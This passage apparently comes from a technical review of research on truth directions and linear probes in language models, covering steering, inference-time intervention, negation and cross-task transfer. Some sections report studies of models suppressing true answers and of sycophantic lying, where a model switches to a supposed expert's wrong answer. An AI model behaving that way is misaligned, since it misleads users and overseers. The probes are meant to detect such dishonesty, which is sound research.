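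Training on opposites strengthened the intervention for cities but, puzzlingly, weakened it for number comparisons, where the mass-mean effect on false statements in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Yet the probe trained on both kinds of comparison was more accurate on Spanish translations than the probe trained on one kind.

The result for the likely-text direction is harder to explain. In the 13B model, its mass-mean version scored 0.70 and 0.54, higher than any logistic-regression direction trained on true and false statements, even though it classifies truth poorly overall. Marks and Tegmark point out that likelihood and truth nearly coincide in affirmative Spanish translations, but they list the result among their open questions. Because of this overlap, the experiment cannot show whether the intervention changes the model's estimate of truth or something closer to how expected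 the text is. Negated translations would separate the two, since likely ones are mostly false, but the table covers only affirmative statements. The truth directions still had larger effects when trained on cities, so likelihood is probably not the whole explanation.

### Other tests of causal effect

If a model uses a truth direction in reasoning, changing the apparent truth of one statement should affect related statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in LLaMA-2-13B with premises and hypotheses based on school science questions. For example, one premise was that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis was an answer about when New York's days are shortest. They moved the premise along a truth direction towards "false", then used the same direction to estimate the probability of the hypothesis.

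Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and those that contradicted it became more probable. If attention heads had simply copied the added vector to the hypothesis, both kinds of hypothesis should have become less probable. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model uses the direction when it relates statements. Schouten and colleagues also gave all their vectors the same length, and logistic regression still had a smaller effect than mass-mean, so length alone does not explain the difference.

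Similar interventions work in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured effects of 0.61 to 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets, using a mean-difference direction from the other five datasets each time. The direction from the base model worked about as well in the versions trained to follow instructions, with differences of at most 0.04. The paper's measure divides by the distance to complete certainty (PD = 1), so the invented example above would score 0.64 instead of 0.85. However, the direction came from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so it may partly encode the answer TRUE itself.

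Results are weaker when the model has to produce a fact instead of judging one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added directions to unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured whether the probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random one. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the mean-difference direction had the weakest effect of the four tested, at 0.155. The strongest, at 0.439, came from their own probe, which is also trained on statements about invented places, drugs and words. They also abbreviate their measure as NIE, but it stands for "normalised interaction effect" and is not comparable with the table above. These results do not contradict Marks and Tegmark, because a direction can be useful for labelling complete claims without helping the model finish incomplete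 ones.

A readable direction can also have no useful effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva suppressed the true answer. Removing the direction of a truth probe with 0.77 accuracy restored the true answer in none of them, while removing a direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11. A more general direction may not help either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that most domain-specific directions made Llama-8B more truthful, while a general one made it less truthful.

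### Inference-time intervention

Flipping a label shows that a direction has an effect, but making a model's own answers more truthful would be more useful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) try to do this with a method called inference-time intervention (ITI), which changes the outputs of selected attention heads while the model generates text. They developed it on LLaMA-7B, which preceded LLaMA-2, and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

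To choose the heads, they ran the model on questions paired with true or false answers and stored each head's output at the last token. They then trained a logistic-regression probe for each head. Many probes did no better than chance on held-out data, but the best reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48. While the model generates an answer, ITI adds

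α · σ · θ

to the output of each selected head at every new token. Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is a strength that the user sets. The additions are constant, so they can be built into the model's weights at almost no computational cost.

The main score on TruthfulQA is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". The table gives scores without and with ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

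| Model | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The mean difference, which did best at flipping labels, also did best at changing freely written answers. On LLaMA-7B, it gave the 42.3% in the table, compared with 34.8% for the logistic-regression direction, 33.4% for CCS and 31.2% for random directions. The directions also transferred without further tuning to three other question sets, with gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

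ITI also made Vicuna worse at predicting ordinary text. The rise in cross-entropy means that Vicuna gave the correct next token only about half as much probability as before, on a geometric average. Its share of informative answers, calculated from the first two columns, fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger interventions make the model answer "I have no comment" more often. When each method could use only 5% of TruthfulQA, putting the examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt worked better than ITI, scoring 49.5% compared with 43.5%. Using both scored 51.4%.

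Li and colleagues suggested that a subset of attention heads plays an especially large role in processing truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca. With the standard ITI vectors, 16 heads chosen by probe accuracy did much better than 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each group. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked equally well on their own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth in the edited heads.

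Later work treats ITI mainly as a baseline to improve on. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises it for applying the same strength to every answer, which can worsen answers that were already correct, and reports much higher scores from adapting the strength. *IDEEA* (2026) replaces the fixed direction with one that depends on the input. But learned interventions don't always bring large gains. The one in *LinEAS* (2025) raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice measures by at most about 5 and 7 percentage points.

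ITI may not suit newer models either. In *REAL* (2025), it helped several Llama models but lowered multiple-choice accuracy from about 40% to 24% in one Qwen2.5 model and 31% in another. However, *REAL* proposes a rival method and may not have tuned ITI as carefully as its own. Scores for written answers are also hard to compare across papers because the GPT-3 models that originally graded them are no longer available, as *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) notes.

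### Truth cones

If many different edits can make a model more truthful, many directions may also be able to flip its judgement of a single fact. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for such directions in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for sets of up to five perpendicular vectors. Each set defines a cone, which consists of all the directions obtained by mixing its vectors with non-negative weights.

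The vectors are trained to meet three conditions. Adding a vector v to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes". Removing the component along v from the activations for a true statement should make it answer "No". Neither change should much affect the model's responses to unrelated instructions. Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing them turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one.

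In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened 100% of the time for cones of every size, and in Gemma-2-9B at least 97% of the time. Smaller models did worse. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate dropped from 100% for two-dimensional cones to 27% for five-dimensional ones. Responses to unrelated instructions changed little in the four models with reported results.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the mean difference captures only one part of how these models represent truth. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the others had similarities of around a billionth. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have similarities of around 0.01 to 0.02, so values this close to zero suggest that the search procedure forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the mean difference. The evidence for additional truth directions is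 therefore that the extra vectors flip answers, but this evidence is limited because Wang and Veitch showed that trained edits can succeed in places with no special connection to truth.

The vectors might control agreement rather than truth. A vector would satisfy both training goals if adding it pushed the model towards "Yes" whatever the statement, and removing it pushed the model towards "No". When Yu and colleagues let the models answer freely, the interventions sometimes produced "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors affect more than the English words "Yes" and "No". Asking the models to answer "Yes" to false statements and "No" to true ones would help distinguish truth from agreement.

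## Negation, layers and task difficulty

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and leaves most of the words unchanged, which makes it a simple test for a truth probe. Many early probes failed this test. Later work traced much of the failure to the training statements and the layer probed. It also found harder cases, such as counting and arithmetic, where the cause of failure is less clear.

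### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen, using both affirmative statements and negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second test, they also trained it on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another topic. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

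| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, wider training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, wider training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results without wider training are worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. The results with wider training seem to support them, but the training data was very unbalanced. For the test on negated facts, it had roughly 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, so a probe could get most of the negated ones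 wrong and still fit the training data well.

CCS did no better, scoring 50% to 57% on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was close to zero because, in two of the three layers, the probes had learned which member of each pair contained the negation. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Subtracting the group means was supposed to prevent this, and it largely would for a linear probe, since both groups then have the same average score. But the probes with reported results had a hidden layer, which can pick up the remaining differences between the groups.

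### A general and a polarity-dependent direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions. In their account, the activation of a statement is approximately

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is a mean activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true statements from false ones, but the separation reverses when the statements are negated.

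The product τp is the truth value that the statement would have without any "not". It is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan".

The algebra is the same as in Marks and Tegmark's suggestion about truth and close association, with t_P in the place of association. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P. After subtracting μ, it gives a negated statement the score

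(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, an affirmative statement scores τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), so the probe always classifies the training statements correctly. It classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gives inverted answers if t_P is longer. The following invented example uses μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).

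| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in four models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Gemma families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

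The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B is a real case in which t_P is longer than t_G. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) trained a direction on affirmative facts in this model. At layer 14, its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this value makes |t_P|² about 2.4 times |t_G|², and the formula correctly predicts the inversion on negated facts.

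The relative lengths of t_G and t_P also matter for methods that look for prominent directions without labels. The difference between a true statement and its false counterpart is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. In an equal mixture of both, the strongest direction is that of the longer vector. When Vicidomini mixed the pairs, the leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. A method that relied on prominence would therefore have swapped true and false for most negated statements.

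Bürger and colleagues used their account to build a classifier called TTPD. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it, TTPD finds a truth direction by least squares and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements by logistic regression. It then projects each activation onto these two directions and trains a small classifier on the two resulting numbers. The full classifier still computes a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The second projection only lets it correct for a constant difference between affirmative and negated statements.

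TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. On 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced a false answer, TTPD scored 95 ± 2%, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. Bürger and colleagues' later conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5%. The direction t_G also works well on more than short factual sentences, but it may not be a basic feature of the model. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers acknowledged that it could be a combination of other features, because no one can test every possible variation in the data.

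### How the directions change across layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they used the activation at the final full stop.

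A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, it worked well on both kinds of statement. Someone who tested the probe only on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was declining. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, the formula predicts inverted scores at layer 7, near-chance scores at layer 12 and correct scores later, which roughly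 matches the results.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The equation can still describe every layer if the lengths of t_G and t_P can vary between layers. The result undermines the assumption that the structure found at one layer is fixed.

They also say that the early probes mainly capture polarity, which is slightly misleading. A direction that only detected "not" would give all affirmative statements the same score, whether true or false. It is more accurate to say that the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, and that later layers combine this with the negation. *How well do truth probes generalise* describes a similar progression with model size, in which small models represent surface features, larger ones represent abstractions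 such as truth, and "close association" comes in between.

Model size also seems to matter, as well as depth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. By this measure, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the inconsistency to the models rather than the probes.

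Their choice of layer explains part of this pattern. They used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong, so we should expect mixed results across topics there. A later layer might have given six successes. But they probed the 70B models at a similar relative depth, layer 33 of 80, and still found better transfer, so layer choice probably isn't the only cause. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even in the last layers of an older model, which also suggests this.

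### Counting and arithmetic

Negation adds one step to retrieving a fact. Poulis and colleagues made statements that need more steps. They used the same knowledge about cities wherever possible, so that harder statements would not also require more obscure facts. For arithmetic, the false answers were within 10 of the correct one, so a model could not reject them by size alone.

The table shows where in the network a probe trained on each of the nine tasks starts to work well, and how much of the total variation in activations lies along that probe's direction at layer 25.

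| Task | Example or description | Truth direction appears | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
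| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late layers | 1.1% |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Late layers | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers | 0.5% |

The two-city counting task behaves like the factual tasks because a model can solve it without counting. It can check whether both cities are in France, as it would check two facts joined by "and". With five cities this shortcut no longer works. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities and found that most of the drop occurred at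 three.

Probes show a similar decline on arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums classified other such sums well but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. A probe trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation sums. However, a probe trained on one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. In these tests, adding operations therefore reduced performance more than changing the type of content.

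A direction that accounts for only 1% of the variation can still separate true from false, as it does for one-operation sums, but it is harder to find. Poulis and colleagues trained each arithmetic probe on 700 statements, while a probe in this model has 4,096 weights, so some of the weak results might improve with more data. The harder statements are also longer, and they could not separate the effect of length from that of the number of steps. However, the difficulty boundary for factual statements appeared in all four models.

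### Asking for a judgement

The statements so far stood alone, with no indication that the model should judge them. Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiments with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon.

The directions changed substantially. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the new directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. For counting and arithmetic, they became more similar in the last layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to prompts with a question. The probes' performance dropped sharply in particular layers for simple and negated facts, and the performance gap was consistently large for the counting tasks.

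Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, though. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation sums reached a mean AUROC of 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks, up from 0.96. Probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Even with the instruction, a probe for three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on its own task, and transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. In the Gemma models, the main improvement was in transfer from counting to simple facts.

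Several controls indicate that the change depends on both the request to judge the statement and the cue to reply. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question gave directions very similar to those for bare statements, while replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Putting nonsense text before the statement and "Answer:" after it changed the directions, but less than the question did, and did not improve transfer.

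A plausible explanation is that the model is already computing its "yes" or "no" answer at this point in the prompt. A probe trained there could detect the upcoming answer, which would take the same form for a sum as for a fact about Paris. This would explain the better transfer even if the model has no single representation of truth for bare statements. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

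### Unfamiliar wording

Unusual wording can also make a statement harder to classify, even when its content stays the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this on ten models by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating statements, and translating them into French and Spanish. It measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability.

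Unlike in most tests of transfer, the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements for each kind of change, then tested them on other statements altered in the same way. A poor result therefore can't come from a probe that learned the wrong thing from ordinary text.

Probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements, and the score fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for classifiers with hidden layers. It was steeper, at −0.64, when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true and used the probabilities of its answers. Scores also fell on three sets of questions, and the decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording.

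More capable models were not reliably more robust. With the nonlinear classifier, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline (−1.53) and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had the mildest (−0.07). Familiar topics were not reliably more robust either. Questions on world history were easy to classify at first but became much harder after small changes, while those on sociology and marketing were robust.

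The paper attributes the decline to shallow knowledge that depends on resemblance to training text. This may be too strong, because typos can make a city's name unrecognisable, and the model may then know the fact but fail to identify the city. Translation lowered the scores considerably without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, cannot explain that drop. Machine translation errors could explain some of it.

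Negation neither raised perplexity nor lowered the nonlinear classifier's score. According to the paper, this is evidence that Levinstein and Herrmann's failure came from their trained probes, not from the model's representations. That conclusion appears to contradict Bao and colleagues.

### Probe, model or linear picture

Most of the disagreement about negation comes from conflating two tests. One is to train a new probe on negated statements. This probe can use the direction t_G − t_P, which separates true from false negated statements well even in a layer where t_P is longer than t_G, so its success shows that the information is present. The other is to apply a probe trained on affirmative statements to negated ones, which tests whether truth has the same direction in both cases. In early layers and smaller models, it often does not. The probe can therefore misclassify negated statements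 even when the model contains the relevant information.

Negation also gives little reason to abandon linear probes. In Vicidomini's experiment, t_G ranked the negated facts almost perfectly at the same layer where the affirmative direction ranked them in reverse. The remedy is to train on similar numbers of affirmative and negated statements and to test several layers, including on statements where truth and association differ.

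The probes are less likely to be the problem when the wording is unusual, because new linear and nonlinear probes both did worse, as did the model's own answers. The altered text probably makes it harder for the model to recognise what the statement says, retrieve the fact, or both, but these experiments don't distinguish between the two.

Failures on counting and arithmetic are the hardest to diagnose. The five-city probe's AUROC of 0.82 shows that the two-city probe missed information along another direction, so it failed partly because it transferred poorly. But an AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many errors. The model may be unable to count reliably, it may represent the result in a way that a weighted sum cannot read, or it may spread the information over several tokens. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers to the same statements would help separate these explanations. Correct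 answers where every linear probe failed would cast doubt on the claim that models represent truth linearly, while matching errors would suggest that the model has limited ability to do the task.

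## One truth direction or many

Truth probes work on some new datasets and fail on others, and researchers have explained this in two ways. Models may have one general truth direction that is hard to find with narrow training data, or they may have separate directions for different kinds of task. The usual transfer tests don't show which explanation is right. Even if a shared direction exists, a probe can fail on a new dataset because training may have found a different direction. Success on many datasets doesn't prove there is a shared direction either, since a probe can combine several unrelated ones.

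### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for a shared direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, with correct and incorrect answers for each. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets.

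They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from the remaining three (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | LLaMA-2-13B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
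| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. TruthfulQA's narrowness, rather than its size, therefore seems to have caused the original failure.

However, Liu and colleagues' probes took as input the joined outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so their result is not one direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream did at least 3 percentage points worse. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote many of the false answers, so a probe could score higher by detecting its style. Style can't fully explain the results, because the mass-mean probe reached 83% on SciQ, a set of science questions that comes with its own wrong answers.

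The two other models did better than LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how model size affects a probe's performance on a single set of true and false statements. With a million labels, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.82 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 in one with 72 billion. These scores are for new statements of the same kind and don't measure transfer to other tasks.

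Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred from much narrower training data. They trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on simple affirmative and negated statements about six topics. The probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions and on questions about a supplied passage. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt made almost no difference.

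In a more practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that about 20% of the rejected answers were correct too. The probe clearly detects something relevant to these answers, but it also accepted many wrong ones.

### Nearly orthogonal probes

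Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Three datasets test general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one tests reading comprehension, one tests biology and two test arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the biology or arithmetic ones.

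Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, exceeded 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low values near-orthogonal, but this is a loose use of the term, because in the 3,584-dimensional space used here even a similarity of 0.3 would suggest that two probes have something in common.

They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the coordinates they used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several coordinates contain the same information, the penalty may keep different ones in different probes.

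Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. A more complex classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better.

However, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets together did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. So a single direction works reasonably well for every task, although Azizian and colleagues needed data from each one to find it. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well.

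That last result suggests how a general probe could exist without a general representation. Suppose that a correct answer moves the activation by (1, 0) in biology and by (0, 1) in arithmetic, and that an incorrect answer moves it the opposite way. The direction (1, 1) then separates correct from incorrect answers in both subjects, although the model represents correctness along a different coordinate in each. A probe's success on kinds of task that were absent from its training is better evidence of a shared representation. Liu and colleagues had moderate success on such tasks after training on 14 kinds, while Azizian and colleagues had little after training on six datasets. The greater variety of training tasks may explain the better result, but the two experiments also used different labels and activations.

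### Five truth types and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues, proposes that both sides are partly right because a model contains general truth directions, directions that work in only one domain, and directions shared by a few domains.

To test this, Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
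- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong

Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science or maths question without any context. It then answered the same question after an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and the dataset kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. In the matched honest cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it.

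In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count these true statements as lies because they go against what the user expects.

The main experiments trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. On the two lying sets, the AUROC of these probes fell to about 0.55.

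The high transfer scores may be slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among these same truth types. They also created many of the false statements by adding "not" or "no" to true ones, so a probe could score slightly higher by detecting negation. But they created others by changing a number or name, so detecting negation alone could not produce an AUROC of 0.99.

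The two failures also need different interpretations. The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. A score near 0.55 matches neither. Probes trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so they ranked most true statements below false ones, as expected from the reversed labels. On the sycophancy set, the labels agree with the model's original answers, so the poor result is a more straightforward failure.

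A probe trained on all the domains performed about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. But they tested the joint probe only on domains included in its training data, so it might combine separate directions, as in the biology and arithmetic example.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

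Ordinary cosine similarity between the probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some between which the probes transferred almost perfectly. This is because cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, although activations vary much more along some than others. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where the activations barely change and still give nearly the same scores.

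Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the dimensions by how much the test data vary along them. For probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the test dataset, including the difference between true and false ones.

Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Weighting each coordinate by its variance makes the numerator 100 − 1 = 99. Both aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb equal 100 + 1 = 101, so the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Four activations with these variances show why it is so high.

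| Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| (10, −1) | 9 | 11 |
| (−10, 1) | −9 | −11 |
| (−10, −1) | −11 | −9 |

The two probes give similar scores to every activation, and the correlation between the scores is exactly 99/101. In general, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data, because aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores.

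In Ying and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, it always accounted for at least 95%, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for as little as 1%.

The paper leaves the theoretical explanation for future work, but the link with correlation makes the result less surprising. One of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain, where it is nearly perfect, so agreeing with it is almost the same as agreeing with the labels. This also limits the measure's practical use, because predicting transfer to a new domain requires labelled data from that domain to train the second probe, and the same data could be used to test transfer directly.

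The measure undermines arguments that rely on ordinary cosine similarity. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions from 50 questions each. In two small models, the ordinary cosine similarities between the directions for school science questions, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were below 0.15 in absolute value. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these tasks have independent directions. But they also report that, on related MMLU questions, using the science direction to choose answers was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. Directions estimated from 50 questions also contain sampling noise, which pushes their cosine similarity towards zero.

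### Sycophancy in base and chat models

The sycophancy result depends partly on whether a model has had post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four truth types other than ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but fell to 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B chat version. The probe direction for sycophancy was also more similar to those for other truth types in the base models.

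Ying and colleagues suggest that this change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The experiment shows only a correlation between the two. The pattern was also less robust in Qwen models, where it appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

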